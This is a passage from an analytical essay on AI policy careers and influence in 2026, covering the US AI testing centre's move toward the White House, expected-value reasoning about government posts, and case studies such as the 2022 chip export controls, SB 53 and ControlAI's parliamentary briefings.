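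The centre lost work and visibility as well as directors. In May, the department removed without explanation a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the executive order took effect. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cybersecurity flaws, and did not list the centre among the agencies involved.

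Despite the pause in publication, the centre has still released draft guidance and some findings about foreign competitors. Its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable of those whose weights anyone can download. The centre and Britain's AI Security Institute also published a joint assessment of another Chinese model that month. NIST has since invited comments, until 22 February 2027, on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI improves a person's ability to do something. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, complained in August that the centre's reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

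Later in the year, the administration renamed the centre again, this time to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

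### What the move to the White House might mean

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would start reporting to two White House officials: Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the change to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official gave a friendlier account, saying Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally.

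Critics think the centre is losing its independence. They fear that the White House will change or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. There is some evidence for this concern, because Cairncross was one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing its reports in June.

Others think, also with some reason, that the centre could gain influence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. While it was in the Commerce Department, the centre was independent, but it had no role in Gold Eagle and was not put in charge of the new tests. A secret warning that reaches the right official just before a decision may prevent more harm than a public report that the official never reads.

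How much influence it gains depends on how much Kratsios and Cairncross have. Axios left Kratsios off its June list of people running AI policy. It said Cairncross was in a worsening dispute with Bessent, whose allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. In October, Trump also made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government. The three officials may therefore have little more influence over White House decisions than before, even though they have moved closer to the White House.

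Two kinds of event would help show who is right. If a company delays or changes a model because CAISI found a problem, the centre has gained influence. If the centre publishes a finding that embarrasses the administration or a company the administration favours, it has kept some independence.

On its page about the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), NIST tasks the centre with leading unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements, with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. NIST also expects the centre to help protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so a recruit who hopes for strict international rules might end up working against them.

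Congress could make the centre harder to push aside. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) had a draft bill that would require the Commerce Department to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within 60 days of enactment. A president can't use a memo to abolish an office required by law, though he can still appoint a weak director. Some of Trump's fellow Republicans also want the centre to do more. In June, Senator Budd asked the White House to let it keep working alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible. But the centre will remain an adviser unless Congress also gives it authority to block releases, or at least makes companies submit to its tests.

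### The new Congress

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, despite heavy spending by groups that favour rapid AI development. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills get a vote. The majority also usually gets more of the committee staff, so Democratic staff jobs will open up, while some experienced Republican staffers will have to look for work.

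A Democratic staffer's job gains the most value in oversight. When Khanna wrote to Lutnick in August about the testing centre's missing reports and departing directors, he was in the minority and could do little if Lutnick ignored him. A committee chair can hold a hearing and, if necessary, issue a subpoena. A staffer who knows which documents to ask for could find out why the centre stopped publishing and what standards Lutnick applied to Anthropic.

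Offices that control the budget matter too. Staff on the appropriations committees could propose doubling CAISI's funding in a bill that has to pass anyway. The increase would cost another $10 million, a tiny amount in a federal budget of roughly $6 trillion.

New laws are harder to pass because Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two thirds of both chambers. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Any serious AI law will need Republican votes, so some jobs in Republican offices will still be valuable. A Republican staffer who can get a senator to support a safety bill may change more than the tenth Democratic staffer working on it. This is a reason for people who are already Republicans to stay, but not for Democrats to pretend to be Republicans, because staff very rarely switch parties and offices consider an applicant's past donations and employers.

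Most of the benefit will go to people who can already do a committee job. 80,000 Hours says a strong performer may go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. Someone who starts as an intern in January 2027 would reach such a role in 2029 or 2030, after another election has decided who controls Congress. They should choose a party because they agree with it, and treat the current majority as a temporary advantage.

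### Conditions that make a post worth more

The events of 2026 suggest five things to check before accepting a job.

The first consideration is the office's authority. The Bureau of Industry and Security can legally block a company from exporting a chip, but if CAISI objects to a model's release, the company can release it anyway unless someone with more power steps in. An office without formal power may still be worth joining, but the applicant should be able to name an official who has that power and has recently acted on the office's advice.

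It also helps if the office has an important decision to make soon. A set date is better evidence of this than a general sense that AI is becoming urgent. For example, the public can comment on CAISSI's guide to measuring uplift until late February, and staff then have to settle the text. That decision is modest, but a tester who joins in time can affect it.

People have less counterfactual impact where others can do the same work well. An office with ten good AI specialists has less need for another, while a state agency with none may need one badly. Federal expertise can also become scarce quickly. Axios reported in June that Cairncross's head of policy was departing, which would leave the administration with even less technical knowledge. But if several experts have just left the same office, an applicant should find out why.

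A boss's willingness to listen is harder to judge from outside. Former staff can help, especially if they can describe a decision the boss changed because of something an employee said. If nobody can think of one, the job is probably worth much less than its title suggests.

Finally, the person has to keep the job long enough to use it. Civil servants have more legal protection than political appointees, and someone with no ties to a controversial company or movement is harder to target. Some officials have attacked effective altruists by name. Even a modest monthly risk adds up if the decision is far away. The table shows the chance of still being in the job when the decision comes, assuming the same risk of losing it every month.

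| Monthly risk of losing the job | Decision in 3 months | Decision in 1 year | Decision in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 78% | 62% |
| 5% | 86% | 54% | 29% |
| 10% | 73% | 28% | 8% |

These conditions multiply, so a post that is excellent in four ways can still be worth little if it fails badly on the fifth. Suppose Maya can become an adviser to a cabinet secretary or a scientist at the testing centre, and the important decision is a year away. The secretary has an 80% chance of making that decision. Maya has a 54% chance of still being in the adviser job by then, and the secretary has a 50% chance of taking her advice. Because the other candidates for the job are good, her advice would raise the chance of a sound decision by only 5 percentage points more than theirs. Her expected contribution as an adviser is 0.8 × 0.54 × 0.5 × 5, or about 1.1 percentage points.

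At the testing centre, she has a 78% chance of keeping her job, her boss has an 80% chance of listening, and her advantage over the runner-up is 10 points. But the centre's view has only a 10% chance of determining the decision, so her contribution is about 0.6 points. If Congress passed a law that raised this 10% to 60%, the same job would be worth about 3.7 points, more than three times as much as advising the secretary. If one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues described in December passes, jobs at the Commerce Department's new regulator may become some of the best in the field.

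The calculation treats the conditions as independent, but they often aren't. Burns was a strong candidate partly because he had worked at leading AI companies, and he reportedly lost the job because of that same experience. The people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the firms that build them, so an administration that quarrels with one of those firms may turn away the people it most needs.

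## What has AI policy work achieved so far?

By December 2026, people worried about advanced AI could claim a part in American export controls on chips, a presidential order, safety laws in three states and a campaign in the British Parliament. Whether they changed these policies is a separate question from whether the policies made AI less dangerous, because a government can pass a law and never enforce it, or make companies publish safety documents that nobody uses.

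### Process tracing

Researchers can't observe what a government would have done without a particular think tank, so they use process tracing to assign credit for a single decision. They follow documents and testimony step by step from a proposal to the decision, and ask whether each piece of evidence fits the claimed influence better than it fits other explanations.

Suppose Maya says that a clause in the testing law came from her memo. If the committee's draft contained the clause before she wrote the memo, she is wrong. If her memo came first, she may be right, but dozens of other people could have suggested the same thing. An odd phrase that appears in both texts would be much better evidence. Say an investigator is 30% confident in Maya's claim, and thinks a shared phrase is 80% likely if the memo was the source and 10% likely if it wasn't. Finding the phrase raises their confidence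 to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 77%. If the phrase is common in the field, and so 60% likely even if the memo wasn't the source, finding it raises their confidence only to 36%.

Process tracing is weak for AI policy because many people usually push for the same measure. Documents may show who took part, but not whose absence would have changed the outcome. Much of the work is also confidential, and the officials who describe it later have reputations to protect.

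Organisations also report their own successes, and they tend to list what is easy to count. In November 2026, GovAI, an AI policy think tank founded in 2016, announced an expansion in Washington (GovAI, 2026). It listed recent publications, 30 fellows in two cohorts, and a course for policy professionals that three groups had completed. It did not list any law or rule that had changed as a result. GovAI may well have influenced some laws or rules, but a donor couldn't tell from the list.

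### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy the most advanced AI chips or make its own. A history of President Biden's China strategy by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, draws on interviews with former officials and describes the decision in detail.

The think tank CSET had been developing proposals for such controls since Trump's first term. Several of its staff then joined the Biden administration. Jason Matheny, its founding director, oversaw technology policy at the White House, and Tarun Chhabra ran the technology team at the National Security Council (NSC). Chhabra and Chris McGuire, who came from the State Department, led the search for points in the chip supply chain where controls would be effective, and for the legal means to impose them.

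The team believed that AI capabilities would keep growing with computing power, so a small early restriction would have large effects later. By the summer of 2021, the NSC's most senior committee had approved its approach, and a plan was ready by the end of the year. The departments argued about it for most of 2022. The Treasury thought that China would catch up anyway, and that America would have more leverage if Chinese companies kept depending on its chips. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo tended to agree, and chipmakers such as Nvidia lobbied hard. Biden eventually sided with the NSC. In August 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and China responded with military exercises around the island, which, one official told Carnegie, "enabled us to pull the trigger".

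Accounts of CSET's role differ. According to Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), the controls give "every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET, through members and alumni in the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny recruited a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, to the White House, and that Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary while the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan replied that he followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The Examiner concedes that these ties don't show that CSET or its donors dictated anyone's views.

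Carnegie's account supports the view that CSET alumni played a large role. They held the posts responsible for writing the plan, which resembled CSET's earlier research and had to overcome serious opposition inside the government. But "directed" overstates their role, because the Pentagon had its own worries about China's military, McGuire had not come from CSET, and Matheny left the White House about four months before the controls appeared.

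Some controls would probably have come without CSET. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), both parties in Congress welcomed them and Republicans wanted more. But the Treasury's opposition suggests they might have come later or covered less. If, without CSET's alumni, there had been an 80% chance of similar controls a year later and a 20% chance of none for five years, the alumni's expected contribution would be 1.8 years of controls (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5). That is a large achievement for a handful of people, but much less than credit for the whole policy.

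It is also uncertain how much of this counts as work on AI risk. Officials justified the controls mainly as a way to stay ahead of China, and changed the goal from a sufficient lead to the largest lead possible. Someone worried about losing control of AI might support this because a bigger lead leaves more room for caution, but that helps only if the leader uses it.

The original controls on chip exports to China have lasted. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the Commerce Department has expanded them "in fits and starts" since October 2022. The Examiner reports that the Trump administration rescinded the rule restricting chip exports, but this seems to refer to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a separate worldwide licensing scheme that Biden's officials issued in their last days in office.

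Export controls also have gaps, some of them deliberate. In January 2026, Trump eased restrictions on Nvidia's H200, a chip with roughly six times the performance of the best one China could previously buy. Euronews' *President Trump again eases restrictions on H200 chip exports to China* (2026) cites a report that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for the year, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. The official in charge of export controls later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

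In November, by contrast, the administration tightened its controls with new rules for overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Many lawmakers still consider the controls full of loopholes, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

Whether the controls work is disputed. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire, who helped design them and so has a stake in the answer, pointed to signs of success. Huawei's product plans partly support his view. According to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, the company didn't expect to release a chip close to the H200 until the end of 2027, so the January decision let China buy a chip that it could not make for almost two years.

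On the other side, *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom, the West's Cold War system of technology controls, did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. CoCom also kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. Davis, who wrote the Jacobin articles, argues in *DeepSeek vs Deep State* that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek contradicts the theory behind the controls. This would be a stronger objection if the controls were meant to stop Chinese companies from building good models at all, rather than to limit their computing power.

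According to an issue brief from the International Center for Law and Economics, the answer depends on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, a chip shortage could limit how widely China deploys it. If it takes much longer, China may have built its own chip industry by then, partly because of the controls, as the Treasury feared.

### The 2023 executive order

Matheny next became head of RAND, a large research organisation that advises the US government. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI companies to share safety test results for their most powerful systems. RAND helped with the order, but the extent of its role is disputed.

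In a Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter to Matheny, Senator Ted Cruz said RAND "apparently had an outsized role". He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting rules. A RAND spokesperson said it had provided only initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was hostile to RAND, which he also accused of assisting with censorship, and RAND had reason to play down its role once the order became controversial.

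Cruz's most specific evidence is that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress. But Alstott testified on 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order. If RAND was already helping with the draft, he may have been describing ideas the White House had accepted. Alstott and Matheny had also worked in Biden's White House, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, so they may have shared these ideas with officials long before either joined RAND. The match shows that RAND and the White House agreed, but it is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

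The White House would probably have issued some order without RAND, since it had already obtained voluntary safety promises from leading companies that July. RAND more likely influenced the details, such as which models the reporting rules covered.

The order lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) says this immediately halted its main safety and transparency requirements. Three days later, Trump told officials to look for anything done under the order that conflicted with his own policy, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*. A RAND paper had warned the previous April that a new president could overturn the order and recommended legislation instead.

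The AI Safety Institute survived under a new name. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* points out that it had a separate legal foundation. When the administration returned to testing models in 2026, it already had a centre with the staff to do it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Fortune (2026) that the change was "a 180". Its immediate causes were Anthropic's Mythos model and the fear of cyberattacks. People who set up the institute in 2023 can therefore fairly claim to have preserved the government's ability to test models, but not to have persuaded Trump to use it.

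The order mostly required companies to report information to the government. It gave officials no general power to block a dangerous model, so even full compliance would have reduced risk only if someone acted on that information.

### California, New York and Illinois

Credit is easier to assign in California, where organisations can publicly sponsor a bill. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024, and one of its three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The Center had organised a well-known statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm.

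California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, over strong opposition from technology companies and investors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. The same day, he announced that a group of experts would advise him on what to do instead.

Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, reporting of dangerous incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener put these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It has no shutdown requirement or compulsory audits.

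The failed bill probably led to the successful one. The dates fit, the same senator wrote both, and Newsom set up the expert group in direct response to SB 1047. Congress had passed nothing similar by September 2025, and it seems unlikely that California would have had this law so soon without the fight over SB 1047. The state could plausibly have passed some transparency law anyway, since it regulates technology more than most states.

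SB 53's effect on risk is harder to see. Sixteen companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and several had done so. For them, the law mostly made a voluntary promise legally binding. That helps if a company would otherwise have dropped its framework under commercial pressure, but SB 53 does not require the framework to be good enough to prevent a disaster.

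New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after its sponsors agreed to bring it much closer to California's law and to cut the maximum fines. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. That law also takes effect in January 2027, and from 2028 it will require the annual independent audits that California left out of SB 53.

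Advocates in three states can't each claim the full value of a safety law. A company that has published a framework for California can give New York the same document, so RAISE mainly adds the faster deadline and another regulator. The audits may add more, because they let an outsider check whether a company follows its own framework. Illinois could also copy much of its text from the other two states, which makes it harder to show that any one group was essential there.

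State laws should last longer than an executive order, because no governor can revoke them alone. The main threat comes from the federal government, where Trump and some members of Congress have tried to undo these laws.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The work of ControlAI, a small campaign group that wants to stop companies from building superintelligent AI, is unusually easy to count. In late 2024 it began contacting British lawmakers, offering each a briefing on extinction risk and then asking for their public support.

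The most detailed assessment is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026). lgonza wrote it with another member of a group that works with ControlAI. The post discloses that some ControlAI staff founded and belong to that group, and that ControlAI commented on a draft. By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement: 93 in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff did the work, starting with no contacts.

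About 48.5% of politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a briefing. Dividing 125 by 160 would exaggerate the success rate, because some lawmakers signed by email or before their meeting began. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, gives a larger count of 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026, but that includes Canada and Germany.

ControlAI deserves the credit for the signatures, since nobody else was collecting them. It's less clear how much each one means. The signatories say that scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk and that superintelligent systems would threaten national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. An MP of the governing party isn't taking much of a risk by supporting a promise the party has already made. The statement also doesn't mention a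 ban. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026), ControlAI explains that it used the campaign to raise awareness and then moved on to arguing for prohibition, which only some of the signatories have backed.

lgonza compared the campaign with eight others and concluded that it was among the fastest in recent British history. It did gather names about twice as quickly as Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won over roughly 45 lawmakers a year. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, whereas ControlAI had fewer than 50 MPs after 16. The People's Pledge had a popular cause, sympathetic newspapers and well-connected leaders, so ControlAI may still have done better with what it had.

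Some lawmakers went further than signing. There were two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped to draft it, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. Sobel also introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had written, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this type very rarely become law. By July, Luciana Berger, a former MP now in the Lords, was leading the effort to have AI recognised as a security threat, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

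None of this had produced a binding British law on superintelligence by early December. Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers, and ministers control most of what Parliament passes. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. ControlAI has briefed the Prime Minister's office, but that doesn't show that anyone there changed their mind.

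ControlAI could measure its effect much better by choosing at random which lawmakers to invite first, then comparing what invited and uninvited lawmakers later said and did about AI. It has to stagger its briefings anyway, because three people can't brief some 1,400 lawmakers at once. Hjort and colleagues did much the same with Brazilian mayors. A difference in speeches, questions and votes would be more convincing evidence than the number of signatures.

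### How the cases compare

| Case | Credit to people worried about AI risk | Durability | Known effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls (2022) | Fairly strong for timing and design, weak for whether controls would exist | More than four years, under two presidents, with some loosening | Limited China's access to chips; effect on danger disputed |
| Executive order (2023) | Moderate, with RAND's share disputed | Less than 15 months | None shown |
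| SB 1047 (2024) | Strong | Vetoed | None directly, but it led towards SB 53 |
| SB 53 (2025) | Fairly strong | In force, but Congress could override it | More disclosure; no measured fall in risk |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Moderate | Starts in January 2027 | None yet |
| SB 315 (2026) | Unclear | Starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | None yet |
| ControlAI's briefings | Strong for signatures, weak for policy | Depends on supporters keeping their seats | None shown |

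It is easier to tell who deserves credit for a list of signatures and a vetoed bill than for the decisions that moved the most money and hardware, partly because major decisions attract more people, and more of them work in secret. Someone who chose a career by how easily they could prove their impact would therefore tend to avoid the largest decisions.

The chip controls are the only case so far in which a few people from this network probably made a very large change that has lasted. They are also the case where informed people disagree most about whether the change made the world safer.

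## Which non-standard routes to influence exist, and how does one find them?

The people behind the chip export controls worked out the policy years before officials wanted it, then took jobs where they could implement it. Ngo and Pace probably had something like this in mind when they recommended non-standard actions, but they did not explain how to find them. It works better to start with a decision and work backwards to what one person could do about it than to try to think of something unusual, because most unusual ideas are bad.

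### A search in four steps

One can find a non-standard route by naming a decision that matters, listing the people who can make or block it, finding a task that nobody competent is doing, and asking what would let someone do that task legitimately.

The decision has to be narrow enough that particular people will make it, such as who may act as an independent verifier of AI companies under federal law. "How should America regulate AI?" is too broad. Several bills would have the government license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check developers' safety work. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft in which the director of the Commerce Department's testing centre would license the verifiers and large developers would have to hire one. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July, has a similar scheme. Daniel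 King, of the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the bill does not write detailed technical standards into law. The verifiers would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, so weak verifiers would weaken the law.

In November, ethanelasky (2026) reported in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a LessWrong post, some conditions that people involved in the drafting had suggested. A verifier might have to be a for-profit company, refuse money from funders affiliated with AI labs, and wait a set period before hiring anyone who had left a lab. ethanelasky warns that such conditions could exclude established evaluators such as METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. METR, for instance, is a non-profit. Groups funded by Coefficient Giving might fail the funding condition because its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.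 All this comes from private conversations, and ethanelasky could not share a draft or name the speakers. Before acting on it, it would be worth asking a staffer whether the conditions are still under discussion.

The next step is to list who decides. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and two House committees with authority over the bill (Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space, and Technology). Bills that have not passed die when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one. Democrats will chair both committees by then, so the most useful people to reach are the committees' Democratic staff and the aides to the two lead sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The Senate and the president can block the bill. If it passes, the officials who license verifiers will decide what its vaguer words mean.

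Fathom, an advocacy group, wants a competitive market of verifiers. Some in the industry object to the June draft's audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Start-ups that sell evaluations would gain if the law shut out METR, which has its own stake in being included. A staffer has reason to discount all of these views. Someone with no stake who can write a definition of independence that excludes captured evaluators but not the best ones is harder to find.

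There is a serious case for strict rules. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and the standard cannot stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism. An effective altruist who asks Congress to let METR in will therefore appear to be doing friends a favour.

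Financial auditing offers a possible compromise. American securities rules let an accounting firm hire someone from a company it audits if that person takes no part in auditing the period when they worked there. Suppose an evaluator has ten researchers, four of whom joined in the past year from four different AI companies. A cooling-off rule for the whole organisation would disqualify it, whereas a recusal rule would remove one person from each of those four companies' audits and leave the other nine.

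The reported conditions don't settle who chooses the verifier, which may matter more. Under the June draft, the developer would hire it. A for-profit verifier with no former lab employees could still lose a client by giving an unfavorable verdict. A clause letting the government assign verifiers would address this directly.

The drafters also have to decide who pays for computing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for the use of their models. OpenAI paid for them, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). If a ban on money from AI companies covers free use of their models, somebody else will have to pay for such inquiries. If the ban doesn't cover free use, the companies can still reward a friendly verifier with it.

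So the neglected task is to write two or three clauses on recusal, assignment and computing costs, with a one-page explanation. An American voter with relevant expertise can send these to a congressional office without anyone's permission. Current lab employees can explain how evaluations work, but they should say who employs them and not reveal anything they have promised to keep secret. Someone paid to persuade Congress may have to register as a lobbyist, and tax law limits how much lobbying an American charity can do. People should drop any plan that would work only if they hid who was behind it.

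### Why success stories mislead

Most unconventional attempts to influence policy are high-variance, and the ones that fail leave few records. Profiles rarely cover people who drafted a clause that no staffer read, or who wrote a newsletter for a year and never heard from the White House.

Suppose 200 people try an unusual route and 5% of them succeed. If 90% of the successes become public but only 5% of the failures do, an outsider will hear of 9 successes and 9 or 10 failures. The route will seem to work about half the time, which is about ten times its true rate. Nobody knows the real proportions for any route except elections, where the authorities publish the losers' results too.

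For each case below, it helps to ask what the person had done before the lucky event and how many others had done the same, because preparation that hundreds of people shared can't explain why one of them succeeded.

### Supplying text and advice from outside

In 2017 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer with no background in politics, began work on a privacy law that he wanted to put directly to California's voters as a ballot initiative. He spent about $3 million, and his campaign collected more than 600,000 signatures. Legislators disliked the idea of a law that would be hard to amend, and technology companies disliked it even more. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed an acceptable bill before the deadline for removing it from the ballot. The legislature passed one on the last possible day, 28 June 2018, and the governor signed it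 within hours.

Mactaggart was lucky in his timing. In March 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and Facebook soon stopped funding the campaign against the initiative. But he had started long before the scandal and had the text ready when it came. The route took a great deal of money, so few people can copy all of it, but others can still combine a finished text with a date by which politicians have to respond to it.

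The idea of licensed verifiers also came from outside government, but took longer. In 2019 Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators to compete in overseeing AI. Fathom later campaigned for a version of this. By September 2026 the California legislature had passed SB 813, under which the state would certify verifiers by 2028, and Congress had its own drafts. Fear of AI-enabled hacking probably helped near the end. Clark went on to co-found Anthropic, which such verifiers would have to check. The proposal may still be a good one, but staffers should know about this connection.

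Giving technical advice takes less work than writing a law. ethanelasky recommends checking whether one's representatives sit on a relevant committee, asking their offices for the staffer who handles AI, and bringing a memo of up to three pages. Staffers give priority to constituents. Some, especially in offices pushing AI safety bills, want to hear from current and former employees of AI labs, but ethanelasky thinks these conversations happen less often than they should. He estimates that the work takes several hours, and considers it a worse use of time for people who find it hard to talk to anyone outside the technology world.

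This advice is untested, since nobody has measured how often such memos change a bill. The experiment with Brazilian mayors suggests that a good briefing can work, but reminder letters were a much easier policy to win support for. Suppose a memo takes 10 hours and has a 0.5% chance of improving the verifier clause, while a year on the committee's staff takes 2,000 hours and has a 20% chance. The memo is then five times as effective per hour. But nobody can write 200 useful memos about one clause, so memos are something to write alongside a job.

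Sometimes only a handful of people are left to persuade. In July, the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill with a provision requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable AI models for catastrophic risk. The House passed the bill without that provision. Three senators and three representatives are now negotiating a final version (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The bill dies unless they agree on a version and both chambers pass it by 5 January. A resident of one of the House negotiators' districts who understands AI testing could be very useful this month, but not after the deadline has passed.

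### Entering at a senior level

Dean Ball got a White House job through his writing rather than by working his way up, as most people do. While working at think tanks, he started a weekly newsletter on AI policy in early 2024 and became a prominent critic of SB 1047. In January 2025, President Trump ordered his staff to produce an AI action plan within 180 days. Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in April, became the plan's main drafter, and left in August, a few weeks after it was published.

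The plan mostly aimed to speed up AI development, but some of it would please people worried about AI. It directed the Commerce Department's testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Outsiders can't tell which of these passages would be missing if someone else had drafted the plan, since three officials senior to the drafter put their names to it and the White House had received thousands of public comments.

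Luck explains much of this. A Democratic White House would have been unlikely to hire a leading opponent of SB 1047, so Ball's route depended on the election. More than a year of weekly essays made it easy for officials to see what he thought and how well he wrote, but many people write about AI policy every week and hardly any of them get such a call. Writing is still a fairly safe choice, because the essays may persuade someone even if no job follows.

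Ball also arrived at a good time. The plan had a fixed deadline about three months away, so even a short stay covered the whole decision. His case is therefore a poor guide to what someone could do in four months without a deadline.

Temporary appointments offer another way in. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or non-profit can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable to four. Special government employees can serve up to 130 days a year while keeping an outside job. These appointments suit people who would never join the civil service, but others may question their loyalty, as happened to Ben Buchanan when reporters discovered that Georgetown still paid his salary. Senior entry can also fail quickly. Collin Burns lasted only days at the testing centre, and the public knows this only because the post was important enough for reporters to notice.

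The verifier rules might give an auditing scholar such a chance. The official who first licenses verifiers will need someone who understands conflicts of interest, and the Commerce Department may not employ anyone who does. A scholar who has already published a detailed proposal would be an obvious person to borrow for a year. The scholar should avoid consulting for a would-be verifier in the meantime.

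### Building a new unit inside the state

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT. The same month Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warned in the *Financial Times* that companies were racing towards "God-like AI". In June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chose him to chair the taskforce. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building such models.

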